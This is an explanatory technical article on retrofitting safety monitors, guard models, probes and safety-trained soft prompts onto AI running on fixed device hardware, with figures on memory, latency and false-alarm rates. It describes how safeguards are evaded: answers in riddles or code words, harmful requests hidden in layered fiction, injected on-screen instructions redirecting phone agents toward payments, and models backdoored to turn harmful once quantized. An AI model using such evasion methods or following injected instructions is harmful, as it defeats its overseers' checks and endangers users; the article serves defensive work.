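# Retrofitting safety measures onto AI systems whose deployed compute is already fixed

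## What a fixed computer allows a safety fix to use

A safety retrofit is a safety measure that a maker adds to a product after selling it or putting it into service. Phones, cars, robots and medical devices now run artificial intelligence on their own computers, and makers sometimes learn only afterwards that a product needs a safeguard they did not plan for, such as a filter on what a chatbot writes or a better way to detect that a driver has stopped watching the road. A maker can send such a product new software over a network but not new hardware, so the retrofit must run on fixed compute, meaning the processor, memory, cooling and power supply that the device already has.

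If a new safety check slows down a cloud service, the operator can pay for more machines. Data-centre machines also fetch a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from memory once for a whole batch of users' requests, whereas a phone fetches them for a single user. A safety measure's overhead is the extra memory, computation and energy it uses, and the delay and heat it adds. On a fixed computer, this overhead leaves less capacity for what the product already does, unless the maker left spare capacity, which is memory and processing time reserved at the time of sale for later software.

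How much the loss matters depends on the device. A phone runs a language model in bursts, producing text that someone reads as it appears, and a slow answer is an annoyance.

A software agent on a local machine works its computer much harder. An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly to carry out a task, with tool calls such as web searches or file edits in between. *OpenJarvis* (2026) reports that most personal agents still send those model calls to the cloud. A maker can add a new check there too. Adding one is harder when the model runs on the user's own machine. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi et al., 2026) describes a coding agent doing one task on an Apple M1 Max laptop. The task took about ten minutes and more than 30 model calls, and the graphics processor repeatedly drew over 40 watts and heated to nearly 95°C.

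Delay is a further problem for a robot or car with a learned controller, a neural network that turns camera images into movements. The surroundings change while the computer is working, so a command that would have been correct earlier can be wrong by the time it arrives.

### Memory, and the bandwidth rule

Memory capacity is the most direct limit. A model has to share memory with the operating system and every open app. In tests for *CORE* (2025), a system for phone agents, a model with 7 billion parameters took up just under 7 GB on a Xiaomi 15 Pro. An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB in total. When a model does not fit, the computer has to read part of it from storage, which is far slower than memory, for every piece of text it produces. The timing formula in *LazyWeights* (2026) shows that these reads then dominate the total time.

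Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory, is a separate limit and often the one that users notice. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token the computer reads practically all the weights but does only about two arithmetic operations with each, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory. This gives a simple rule for the top speed:

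tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read for each token

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to an 8-billion-parameter model that occupies 4 GB. A flagship phone with 77 GB/s of memory bandwidth can reach about 19 tokens a second, while an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, could reach 838 for a single user. Giving the phone's chip more arithmetic power but the same memory would not raise its limit.

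Eight billion parameters fit into 4 GB only because of quantization, which stores each of a model's numbers in fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16. This cuts both the memory the model needs and the data the computer reads for each token to about a quarter. The rounding loses some precision, usually with little effect on ordinary benchmarks. Nearly every language model on a phone depends on quantization.

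Suppose a phone runs a 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. The weights take 1.5 GB, which is within the 1 to 3 GB per token that *MNN-AECS* (2025) gives for phone models of up to that size. If the memory bandwidth is 60 GB/s, the phone can generate at most 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40 tokens a second.

The maker then decides that the phone needs a monitor, a component that checks a system's inputs, outputs or actions and can raise an alarm or block them. A monitor can be a few lines of code or a neural network, and one that is itself a language model is called a guard model. Suppose the maker adds a guard model with 1 billion parameters, also at 4 bits, which takes up 0.5 GB. If it runs on every token, the phone reads 2 GB for each token and the speed ceiling drops by a quarter, to 60 ÷ 2, or 30 tokens a second. A 300-token answer that took 7.5 seconds now takes 10.

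A monitor that does not quite fit in memory can slow generation far more than its size suggests. If memory is already full and the monitor's 0.5 GB has to be read from storage for every token, at an assumed 2 GB/s, each token takes an extra quarter of a second and generation falls below four tokens a second.

If the monitor runs once per answer, the delay it adds depends on the processor. Generation goes back to 40 tokens a second, and the monitor reads the finished text in one pass. Reading uses less bandwidth per token than writing because the processor can handle many tokens in parallel for each weight it fetches. Fetching all 0.5 GB of weights once takes about 8 milliseconds, so the main limit is now arithmetic. Two operations for each of a billion weights, over 300 tokens, come to 0.6 trillion operations. The AI accelerator in a recent iPhone, rated at 35 trillion operations a second,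 would need less than 20 milliseconds at its peak. An ordinary phone processor is much slower. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) measured up to 2.5 seconds to the first token on one, using a guard model of about this size. With a 2.5-second delay, the answer is ready after 10 seconds, the same as with the monitor that ran on every token.

A monitor that checks every token can stop an answer mid-sentence. If it checks only at the end, the user either has to wait for the whole answer or can read it before the monitor flags it. Either way, the monitor takes up half a gigabyte of memory, unless the phone reloads it each time it runs.

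The bandwidth rule gives a maximum speed, and real machines fall short of it by very different amounts. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips. Running one of these models, a modest chip reached 81% of the speed the rule allows, while the H100 reached only 27%, in large part because it sat idle between small jobs. Chen's version of the rule also counts the model's stored record of the conversation so far, which grows with the length of the text. On the modest chip, a step at 16 bits took 62 milliseconds. One common 4-bit implementation reduced that to 59 milliseconds and another to 17. Both saved about the same number of bytes, but only the second had software well matched to the chip. Few people may still write such software for the chip in an old device, so quantizing a model there may not bring the speedup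 that the saving in bytes suggests.

Makers can also shrink a model by distillation, which trains a model that is smaller or takes less compute to run. The new model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a larger model, or of a whole system of models and checks. The maker does the compute-heavy training once, on its own machines, and sends only the small finished model to the device. That model can be a new monitor or a replacement for the model already there.

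### Processing time, heat and battery

A monitor also needs processor time. *LOCAL* (2026) points out that on a device that runs its own agent, the user's request, the model that judges the agent's work and any further training all draw on the same resources. How long a check takes depends heavily on how much it has to write. In tests for *PAAC* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model on an Apple M4 Pro removed private details from requests before they went to the cloud. On airline customer-service tasks, this first step took 29.6 of the 47 seconds of on-device work, because the model had to write out most of a customer's record again. A monitor that only has to answer "safe" or "unsafe" takes much less time.

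A safety fix need not be a language model. Pham and colleagues built a supervisor for local agents out of decision trees, a simple kind of classifier that takes little compute. It uses numbers that the agent's model already produces, such as the probability of each token, to stop tasks that seem bound to fail. Each run of the classifier uses less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours, and the supervisor cut wasted energy by 15 to 20%. They warn that a large language model in the same role could use up the savings. However, harmful tasks are harder to spot than failing ones, and their tests don't show that signals requiring so little compute would be enough for safety.

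All of these figures get worse as the device heats up. Phones have no fans, and their makers try to keep the back of the case below about 42°C, so a hot phone slows its own processor. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model write 20 long answers in a row on several devices. The iPhone 16 Pro began at 40.5 tokens a second and ended near 23.7. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra, with its screen off and its settings chosen to limit heating, peaked at 12.2 and settled around 10. They tested one phone of each kind with one prompt, so other models will not slow by exactly the same percentages, but they will surely slow. If the phone in the worked example lost the same share of its speed as the iPhone, its 30 tokens a second with a monitor would fall to between 17 and 18.

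That slowdown may be acceptable for a chat. People read about 4.8 tokens a second on average, according to a study cited in *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and even the hot phone with its monitor generates text more than three times that fast. *EnerInfer* found a lot of this slack when it ran a phone's accelerator and memory at lower clock speeds, which cut their power use by 44% and still produced more than 10 tokens a second. A maker could use some of that slack for a safety check. By contrast, an agent doesn't have to wait for a reader, so any slowdown makes its task take longer.

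Battery capacity is the last limit on a fixed device. The iPhone in the sustained test lost 5% of its charge over 20 answers, so a full charge would last for roughly 400. If energy use rose in proportion to the bytes read, running a monitor of the relative size used above on every token would reduce that to about 300. This rough estimate is probably optimistic, because a phone that slows down from heat runs for longer and can use more energy in total (*Sustainability Is Not Linear*, 2026).

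### Deadlines, and why the average misleads

Machines that move run a control loop, in which they repeatedly read their sensors, compute a command and act on it. Each cycle has a deadline, which is about 33 milliseconds for a robot arm that handles objects. In *Beyond LLM Serving*, Jung, Moon and colleagues (2026) timed four robot models on a Jetson AGX Orin, an Nvidia computer for robots, and found that a single call to a model took between 304 and 2,603 milliseconds.

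Robots can manage with such a model because it produces a batch of future movements in one call, and the computer can work on the next batch while the arm carries out the current one. But this means the arm acts on what the camera saw some time ago. When Jung and colleagues made simulated robots do more of their computing while moving, the robots completed tasks up to 3.9 times faster, but their success rates fell by as much as 56 percentage points.

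Even a newer computer may leave no time for a safety monitor. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran 18 robot models on the Jetson AGX Thor, the Orin's successor. Calls took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds, and only 10 of the 19 configurations produced movements fast enough to keep up with a controller running 20 rounds a second. Many configurations therefore had no time to spare for a monitor. Switching to a smaller model may not free any, because the number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation in delay, and the number of sequential steps mattered far more.

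With a deadline, the worst case matters more than the average. A controller running 20 rounds a second completes 72,000 rounds an hour, so a monitor that finishes on time in 99.9% of them still causes 72 late rounds every hour. Engineers therefore budget for the longest times. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the rule that the longest computation, the longest wait for other programs and the largest variation in starting time must add up to less than the deadline. If a round lasts 50 milliseconds and these three already come to 30, 10 and 2, a monitor that runs before each command must finish in less than 8 milliseconds, even on its slowest run. Testing alone cannot prove that it will, because the slowest run observed may not be the slowest possible.

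Late rounds also tend to come at bad moments. Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, found that the delays of self-driving software grow with traffic density, so the computer is slowest when there is most to react to. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, delayed the model controlling a simulated robot arm by 400 milliseconds and counted the runs in which the arm knocked over other objects or pressed too hard. The delay raised the share of such runs by 3.5 percentage points when the camera was where it had been in training, and by 37 points when the camera was turned by 60 degrees. They argue that an unfamiliar view and a late command each use up some of the safety margin, and harm comes once the margin is gone. The evidence is for one model in simulation, but it suggests that a maker who tests a retrofit's delay only under normal conditions will badly underestimate the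 harm it can do.

For a car, the effect of delay is partly plain geometry. The stopping distance is

*d* = *v*² / 2*a* + *vL*

where *v* is the speed, *a* the strongest braking and *L* the delay between sensing and acting. At 15 metres a second (54 km/h), every 100 milliseconds of delay adds a metre and a half. But the harm does not grow as evenly as the distance. Weng and Yun (2026), in a paper on driving networks that can switch between image resolutions, added delays to a learned driver in a simulator. Up to 100 milliseconds, the car finished at least 91% of its routes. Around 150 came what they call a cliff, and at 200 there were collisions in 83 to 100% of the runs. They made only 12 runs for each setting, so the edge of the cliff is uncertain. Its existence means that a monitor costing 50 milliseconds could be harmless in a car that now reacts within 50 and ruinous in one that takes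 150.

Some of the waiting comes from the way programs share a chip. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a language model and a motor controller running on the same accelerator. The controller missed 74% of its deadlines, and still missed 72% when part of the weights were stored in much faster memory. The misses stopped only when the language model also had to pause at short intervals so the controller could run. An update can change scheduling, which is encouraging. However, Song and colleagues tested the pauses together with the new memory and a faster way of choosing the robot's next step, so their results don't show that better scheduling alone would stop the misses on an old chip.

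### Five positions and four questions

A maker can send a fix as an over-the-air update, which delivers new software or weights to the device through a network. If the fault is a safety defect, the maker may also have to announce a recall, a formal action to correct or remove the product. The remedy can be a repair, a replacement or a refund. It can also be only a software update, in which case the recalled device stays where it is and keeps its old computer.

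People who accept all the limits above still disagree about what a maker should do. Five positions cover most of the ground.

1. Add a small monitor to the device. It works without a connection, keeps private data where they are and leaves the main model alone, and good compression can make its overhead bearable.
2. Train the safe behaviour into the installed model. New weights of the same size take no more memory and run no slower than the old ones. A lighter variant is a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors that goes in front of the user's input and changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights.
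3. Surround the learned system with a safety controller, a simple program that engineers can check and that overrides the learned system when it nears a dangerous state. It needs little computation, and engineers can put a firm bound on its slowest run.
4. Restrict the device or check it from elsewhere. The maker can switch off the risky function, lower a speed limit, or have a larger computer do the checking where a connection exists and the deadline allows the round trip.
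5. Replace the computer at the maker's expense. If a safe version of the product does not fit the hardware, the buyer should not have to live with an unsafe or diminished one.

A given device's memory and deadlines rule out some of these options, and the choice among the rest depends on four factual questions.

If engineers can fit a newer, larger and safer model into an old computer's memory and still have it respond in time, few owners need new hardware. Otherwise, the computer lacks the capacity for fixes that rely on retraining or added monitors, and the remaining options are to restrict the system or replace the hardware. Tesla's Hardware 3, the driving computer in many of the company's older cars, is a current test case.

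A monitor, new weights, a safety controller and most restrictions all have to arrive as software, so they can be added only to devices that still receive updates. Compressing a monitor to fit on a phone does not help if the phone no longer gets updates.

If the same accidents continue after a software recall, the fix that fitted the old computer was not enough to remove the hazard, which strengthens the case for restricting the function or replacing the hardware.

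Installing a fix may do more harm than waiting. A failed update can disable a working device, and replacing the computer in an implant requires surgery. This is mainly an objection to replacement, but the risk of a faulty update means it can also apply to any of the other four positions.

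## First position: add a small monitor to the device

The first position is to leave the product's main model unchanged and add a much smaller model to check it. Its supporters argue that the maker has already tested the main model, and new weights can change behaviour that passed those tests, so the maker would have to run them all again. A separate monitor can only let something through or stop it, and the maker can retrain and release it separately. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) make this argument in *MobileGrail* for phone agents, which carry out a user's request by tapping and typing in apps. They add that training the agent itself to be safer makes it somewhat less capable, and that the maker has to retrain it as attacks change.

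Supporters of this position also cite privacy. A monitor needs access to the same screens as the agent, including those showing payments, messages and medical records. Most monitors for phone agents run in the cloud (an option under the fourth position), so the contents of every screen go to a company's servers. A monitor on the phone keeps that data on the device.

A monitor with its own weights also keeps working when something is wrong with the main model. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Mondal and colleagues (2025) put seven small quantized models on a phone and gave them 50 undisguised harmful requests. Three of the models answered between 86% and 90% of the requests, but 12% with a small filter in front. Nakka and colleagues also worry about attackers altering models to behave well at full precision and turn harmful once quantized. A phone's owner could unknowingly download such a model, and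 only a check outside the model would help.

Part of a monitor can be plain rules. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) added staged checks on a 4-billion-parameter model's requests and answers, and kept the rules and thresholds in settings that a maker can edit without retraining the model. The checks blocked 88% of 200 harmful prompts, up from 69% with the model's own refusals, but they also blocked 10.5% of 200 harmless prompts, up from 1.5%.

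The app has to change too, because a check is of little use unless it can stop the steps that follow. When Zhou and colleagues recorded the first check's refusals but didn't enforce them, the system stopped 54% of harmful requests, down from 81.5%.

### Four ways to make a monitor cheap

An early approach was to compress an existing guard model. In 2024, Fedorov and colleagues described Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, which they made from a guard model with about a billion parameters. They removed parts of the network, stored most of the remaining weights in 4 bits each and trained the model to imitate a larger guard. The compressed model took up 440 MB, about a seventh of the original size, and judged texts about as well as the original. It was still slow, as the 2.5-second delay in the earlier example showed.

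A classifier can be smaller and faster because it reads the input once and outputs a probability for each label, without writing any text. For LiteLMGuard, Nakka and colleagues trained a small one on 2,440 prompts generated with GPT-4o, half of which a model should answer and half of which it should refuse. The classifier took about 135 milliseconds on average across three phones, and a Samsung Galaxy S21 from 2021 was no slower than the two newer phones. Every prompt in the test behind its reported 94% accuracy was harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

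Many recent guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which is slow on a phone. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested whether the reasoning helps. Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter model on the same 127,465 examples twice, once to write reasoning before its verdict and once to give only the verdict. The model scored an F1 of 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if a monitor catches most harmful texts and raises few false alarms. Resampling the reasoning changed the majority verdict for only about 5% of inputs, so the model seems to settle on its answer before it starts to write. LeanGuard, Na's 395-million-parameter classifier, scored 82.9 in a single pass.

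Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the reasoning guard's computation, but this assumes the reasoning guard rereads the full input for every token it writes. Most software avoids that by storing earlier results. By the bandwidth rule, the reduction in time on a phone is still large. On the 60 GB/s phone from the earlier example, a 1.24-billion-parameter guard at 4 bits reads 0.62 GB per token, so 100 tokens of reasoning take at least a second. LeanGuard at the same precision would read its 0.2 GB once, in about 3 milliseconds, plus some time for arithmetic. Na did not time LeanGuard on a phone.

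An even cheaper monitor uses numbers that the main model computes anyway. For every token, the model produces long vectors that encode what the text is about. A linear probe multiplies each entry of such a vector **h** by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **w** holds the weights, *b* is a learned constant and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If **h** has 3,000 entries, the probe needs 3,000 multiplications for each token, while a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 3 billion.

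*PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, builds on this idea. It combines vectors from several layers of the main model, and some versions also keep a running summary of the text so far. On requests to a 9-billion-parameter model, the best versions reached an average F1 of 83.6, about the same as the 83.4 of a separate 8-billion-parameter guard model. The monitor reduced a server's output by less than 3%. Of the harmful answers it caught, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text, early enough to stop most of the answer.

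LoRA-Guard, which Elesedy, Esperanca and colleagues published in 2024, is a middle option between a probe and a separate guard. It adds a small correction to some of the main model's weight matrices, and each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 3,000 by 3,000 and thin matrices 8 numbers wide, the correction takes 48,000 numbers instead of 9 million. The device switches the corrections on to judge a text and off to write one, so the main model's writing stays the same. LoRA-Guard saves nearly all the memory a second model would need, but each check still takes a full pass through the main model.

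With both methods, the monitor loses some of the independence that made it attractive. *PGuard* needs separate training for each main model, so a maker who updates the main model must also update the monitor. If someone has tampered with the main model, its internal signals may no longer mean what they did when the monitor was trained.

The last way to save is a cascade, in which a fast check handles the easy cases and passes only doubtful ones to a slower, better check. If the fast check takes *t*₁, a share *p* of cases goes further, the hand-off takes *h* and the better check takes *t*₂, the average delay is

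*t* = *t*₁ + *p*(*h* + *t*₂)

Hao Chen's *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) split the work in this way between a server's ordinary processor and an AI accelerator. A classifier based on word counts ran on the processor and decided every case in which it was at least 70% confident. The rest went to a 322-million-parameter model on the accelerator. In a live test, only 7 of 130 requests reached the larger model, but the average delay was still 41.6 milliseconds because the classifier alone took 38.9. The larger model took only 21.8, plus 28.8 for the hand-off between the two programs. The cascade therefore saved time only if every request would otherwise have needed that hand-off. A phone app that can call its accelerator directly would do better to send every request there.

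A cascade's accuracy is also limited, because the better check can clear a false alarm but never receives a harmful text that the first check let through. When *PGuard* passed its alarms to a larger guard model, the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms.

### What the savings on servers leave out

Anthropic has combined several of these methods on its servers. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for requests and another for answers. It added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Attackers found they could make the model answer in riddles or code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that read only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, which takes about 50% more computation.

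A cascade whose first classifier was a third the size of its second, together with better software, cut the system's compute by a factor of 5.4. Replacing the first classifier with a linear probe, and adding the probe's score to the second classifier's, cut compute by a factor of more than 40 relative to the single classifier. If the original 23% is a fair starting point, the final overhead is a little under 1% (23 × 1.5 ÷ 40). The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

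A phone could run the probe, but the second classifier is harder to copy. On a server, one copy serves everyone, so it hardly matters that most requests never reach it. A phone would have to keep it in memory all day for a few doubtful cases, or load it when needed and push something else out of memory. Anthropic's second classifier is also a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a cloud model.

The low rate of flags may not carry over either. Anthropic's system screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. *PGuard* covers 29 kinds of harm and raised false alarms on about 4 to 5% of ordinary requests. Its results are mildly encouraging about whether a small model's internal signals are good enough for a probe. Scores on text requests were only one or two points higher with a 122-billion-parameter model than with an 8-billion-parameter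 one, though phone models are often smaller than either.

### MobileGrail, a monitor for phone agents

The monitors described so far judge a single request or answer. Monitoring an agent requires more context, because whether a tap on "Confirm" does harm depends on what the user asked for, perhaps many screens earlier. Zhang and colleagues built MobileGrail for this purpose. It is a model with about 2 billion parameters that reads screenshots and judges each action before the agent carries it out.

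In the main example, a user asks an agent to send $30 to Daniel. The agent finds Daniel's number in WhatsApp at step 2 but selects someone else in the payment app at step 6. At step 8 it taps "Send", which only opens a dialog, and at step 9 it taps "Confirm", which moves the money. A small monitor on a phone can process only a short history, so MobileGrail receives the current screen and at most three earlier ones. By step 6, these no longer include the screen with Daniel's number.

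MobileGrail therefore keeps a short record, which it updates at every step. One part holds what the user has authorised, together with details found during the task, such as Daniel's number and where it came from. Another holds on-screen instructions that the user did not approve, and actions that conflict with the request. A list of finished operations lets the monitor detect when a payment is about to go out twice. In a test without the record, the share of violations the monitor intercepted was 10 percentage points lower, and the share of harmless tasks it blocked was 15 points higher.

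The monitor also gives two labels. "Unsafe" marks the action that does the damage, step 9 in the example. "Block" is the decision to step in, which can come at any time from step 6 onwards, once the user's request no longer explains what the agent is doing. Earlier monitors had one label for both, so to make them step in early, developers had to label preparatory steps, such as opening an app, as unsafe. The monitors then learned to reject harmless tasks that began the same way.

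For training, Zhang and colleagues set up 32 apps, 22 of them imitations, and recorded what each tap changed in the app's data, so they knew which tap had sent the money or shared the file. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a large cloud model, then wrote the record, the reasons and both labels for 21,605 steps, using long instructions and examples. Through a form of distillation, MobileGrail learned to produce the same output without most of those instructions and examples.

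A round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, then improved the monitor's timing. The monitor gained 2 points for blocking the damaging action and lost 2 for allowing it. Outside the period in which a block was justified, it gained 1 point for allowing a step and lost 1 for blocking it. Within that period, but before the damage, neither choice changed the score, so the monitor could block at any step without penalty. It gained or lost a further point for the "unsafe" label.

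Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor on 210 recorded tasks that go wrong. Each is paired with a harmless task, usually one in which the agent does the same thing with the user's permission. The table shows the results for the original 2-billion-parameter model, two versions of MobileGrail and the cloud model used to train it.

| Monitor | Violations intercepted | Blocked too early | Harmless tasks blocked | Median delay per step |
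|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original small model | 64.5% | 58.6% | 75.7% | not timed |
| MobileGrail after both stages of training | 76.2% | 5.2% | 15.7% | not timed on a phone |
| MobileGrail as timed on a phone | 71.4% | 6.6% | 14.3% | 4.7 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in the cloud | 95.5% | 13.4% | 7.6% | 5.1 s |

The version on the phone had only the first stage of training, gave short reasons and stored its weights in 4 bits. It ran on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a chip for expensive phones, and one step in ten took more than 7.4 seconds. An older phone would presumably take longer.

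The fully trained version also monitored a live agent on 110 tasks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, while partly successful ones rose from 12 to 18, since an attack the monitor stops halfway counts as partial. The number of tasks the agent completed rose from 48 to 58. When MobileGrail blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation of what was wrong, so the agent can often return to the user's task.

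If a user gives an agent 20 tasks a day, MobileGrail would needlessly block about three of them at its false-block rate of 15.7%, or 2.9 with the version timed on a phone. This probably overestimates the number in ordinary use, because the harmless tasks in the test all involved sensitive operations such as payments, deletions and shared files. If only 5 of the 20 tasks involve such operations and the monitor never blocks the others, the estimate falls to 0.8 a day. That may be tolerable if the agent can correct itself, but less so if it has to stop and ask.

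Real attacks are much rarer than sensitive tasks. If one sensitive task in a thousand contained an attack, MobileGrail would wrongly block about 157 tasks for every attack that occurred and would miss about one attack in five. Users who see mostly false alarms may well switch the monitor off.

### Unfamiliar attacks

The main objection to small monitors is that they learn the attacks in their training data and miss others, and there is good evidence for this. Nakka and colleagues tested several guard models on harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside a layered fictional story. Llama Guard 2 caught all 50 plain requests in one set but only 4% of the disguised ones. But their own filter, a much smaller model, caught every request disguised this way, although its training included no such tricks. It also caught 94% of the prompts from an automated attack program in one set and 84%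 in another.

COGNIT-Guard's accuracy dropped more. The 322-million-parameter model was right on 98.9% of new questions about Chinese law and compliance, the subject it was trained on. On 2,100 general safety questions, a version also trained on some general examples was right on 65%. Since two thirds of those questions were safe, a monitor that called everything safe would have scored 67%. Going by Hao Chen's figures, the model caught only about a third of the unsafe questions and raised a false alarm on a fifth of the safe ones. Chen had converted the questions from multiple-choice items, so the test may be unfair, but the drop is very large.

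MobileGrail intercepted 76.0% of violations in apps absent from its training, nearly the same as the 76.7% it intercepted in apps it had seen. However, the same automated process produced the attacks for both training and testing. The result shows that the monitor can cope with a new banking app, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor can cope with a new kind of fraud.

A monitor with a good average score can still miss many harmful texts when the maker allows few false alarms. With false alarms held to 1% of harmless texts, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful ones, while the reasoning guard that Na compared it with caught only 10.1%. A maker can catch more by accepting more false alarms, but when attacks are rare, false alarms can then outnumber real ones.

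A monitor on a phone faces a further problem if the attacker owns the phone. The people who attacked Anthropic's earlier system needed 695,000 queries to find 13 serious weaknesses, and a company can watch for that kind of activity on its servers. A phone's owner can try as many prompts as they like in private, or remove the monitor. The case for a monitor is stronger when the owner is the one at risk, as with MobileGrail, which mostly protects users from other people's messages and websites. Those attackers can also study a copy of the monitor, but they cannot switch off the one on the user's phone.

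Supporters of this position reply that a small monitor is quick to retrain when a new attack appears. The first stage of MobileGrail's training took about two hours on four graphics processors. LeanGuard came within 0.6 points of a full reasoning guard after training on a quarter of the data. Retraining on new attacks can damage a monitor's existing abilities, but Chen found that mixing in 458 general examples more than made up for the loss. I find this reply fairly convincing for attacks that the maker hears about, as long as the device still receives updates.

 

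### Delay and memory

A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters for a chatbot, but an agent's monitor adds a delay at every step. The tasks in MobileGrail's training data average about 10 steps, and the mean delay on the phone was 5.1 seconds per step, so the monitor would add about 50 seconds to a typical task. Robots and cars have deadlines measured in milliseconds, so their monitors, covered under the third position, are quite different.

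Shortening the written reasons cut the median delay from 5.9 to 4.7 seconds, but the share of harmless tasks blocked rose from 10.5% to 14.3%. In Na's result, written reasoning made no difference, but Na expected it to matter for decisions that take several steps. Checking whether a payment matches a request from seven screens ago is one such decision.

A maker could also let the agent continue while the monitor works, and make it wait only before actions that might do damage. Those actions can be hard to identify. In Dropbox, for example, "Delete link" opens a dialog, while "Share" takes effect at once. The monitor also has to update its record before it can judge a risky action, so if the agent takes more than one step every five seconds, it will still have to wait later for the monitor to catch up. Even so, this approach would save the user time on tasks that are mostly reading and scrolling.

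Memory is harder to save. MobileGrail's weights should take up about 1 GB at 4 bits, but the running program used 3.67 GiB. A version built on a different small model needed only 1.1 GiB and took 5.6 seconds per step on the phone. It intercepted 59% of violations before compression. The 7-billion-parameter phone agent described earlier would nearly fill an iPhone 16 Pro's memory by itself, leaving no room for either monitor. A probe on the agent's internal signals would fit, but none of these studies has shown that a probe can keep track of what a user authorised.

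The agent in MobileGrail's live test had 27 billion parameters, which would take 13.5 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. An agent that large normally runs in the cloud, which leaves the phone's memory free for the monitor. But a cloud agent already receives the user's screens, so a local monitor protects much less privacy. If the agent runs on the phone, the screens can stay there, but the agent and monitor must share its memory. The maker may then prefer to train the safe behaviour into the agent itself, or to distil it into a soft prompt, which takes up almost no memory.

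## Second position: train the safe behaviour into the installed model

The second position is to train the installed model to give the answers that it and a monitor would give together. This may work on a phone without room for both models, because the maker needs the monitor only during training, on its own machines.

The maker can do this by retraining all the weights, which take up the same space afterwards. It can also add a low-rank adapter, a small correction to the weight matrices of the kind LoRA-Guard uses for its checks. Deleting weights can work too. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that removing about 3% of Mistral-Nemo's parameters, selected because they contributed to unsafe answers, reduced the model's rate of unsafe answers from 24.2% to 4.3%.

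The lightest option is a soft prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at Qualcomm, whose chips are in many phones, tested this on small models of the kind that run on phones (*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, 2026).

### Copying a guarded model

Let *x* be the user's prompt and *y* the main model's answer. A guard model reads both and estimates the probability *s* that *y* is safe. The combined system returns *y* with probability *s* and otherwise returns a fixed refusal, such as "Sorry, I cannot help with this matter."

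Suppose 30% of the main model's answers to some prompt are harmful and the guard catches all of them. The combined system refuses 30% of the time and gives a harmless answer the other 70%. Alfarra and colleagues train a single model, the original plus a soft prompt, to produce the same mixture of refusals and harmless answers.

To measure how close it comes, they use the total-variation distance. If *p*(*r*) is the probability that the combined system gives the response *r*, and *q*(*r*) is the same probability for the trained model, the distance is

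*D* = ½ Σ |*p*(*r*) − *q*(*r*)|

with the sum running over all possible responses. It is 0 if the two systems behave identically and 1 if they never give the same response. If the trained model in the example refuses only 20% of the time, gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and otherwise matches the combined system, then *D* = ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

This distance limits how differently the two systems can behave. Let φ(*r*) be a judge's score for response *r*, between −1 and 1. The systems' average scores differ by Σ φ(*r*)(*p*(*r*) − *q*(*r*)). Since φ(*r*) never exceeds 1 in size, the difference is at most Σ |*p*(*r*) − *q*(*r*)|, which is 2*D*. For a yes-or-no verdict, scored 1 or 0, the limit is *D*. In the example, the trained model gives harmful answers 10 percentage points more often than the combined system, which equals the limit. The bound holds for every judge, including people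 who had no part in the training.

No computer can add up the distance over all possible texts, so the training works with one sampled answer at a time. Once the main model has written *y*, the combined system can only return *y* or the refusal. The overlap between the two systems is then min(*q*(*y*), *s*) + min(*q*(refusal), 1 − *s*), and *D* is at most 1 minus the average overlap. Whole texts have tiny probabilities, which makes this limit hard to optimise directly, so Alfarra and colleagues maximise a version with logarithms:

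*s* · min(0, log(*q*(*y*)/*s*)) + (1 − *s*) · min(0, log(*q*(refusal)/(1 − *s*)))

The term with *y* keeps the model close to its original answer when the guard classifies that answer as safe, and the other term trains the model to refuse. If the guard gives a 90% probability that an answer is harmful, the refusal term raises the probability of refusing to 0.9 and then has no further effect. Training needs only prompts, because the guard scores the answers. One pass through 10,000 prompts was enough.

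The mathematical guarantee is weaker than it looks. If a harmless prompt has 1,000 equally likely good answers and the trained model behaves exactly like the original, the true distance between them is 0. But the upper limit that underlies the training is 1 − 1/1,000, or 0.999, because the trained model would rarely repeat the one answer in the sample. Training can therefore bring the two systems closer without showing how far apart they still are, and the maker has to find that out by testing.

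### Why 100 vectors can be enough

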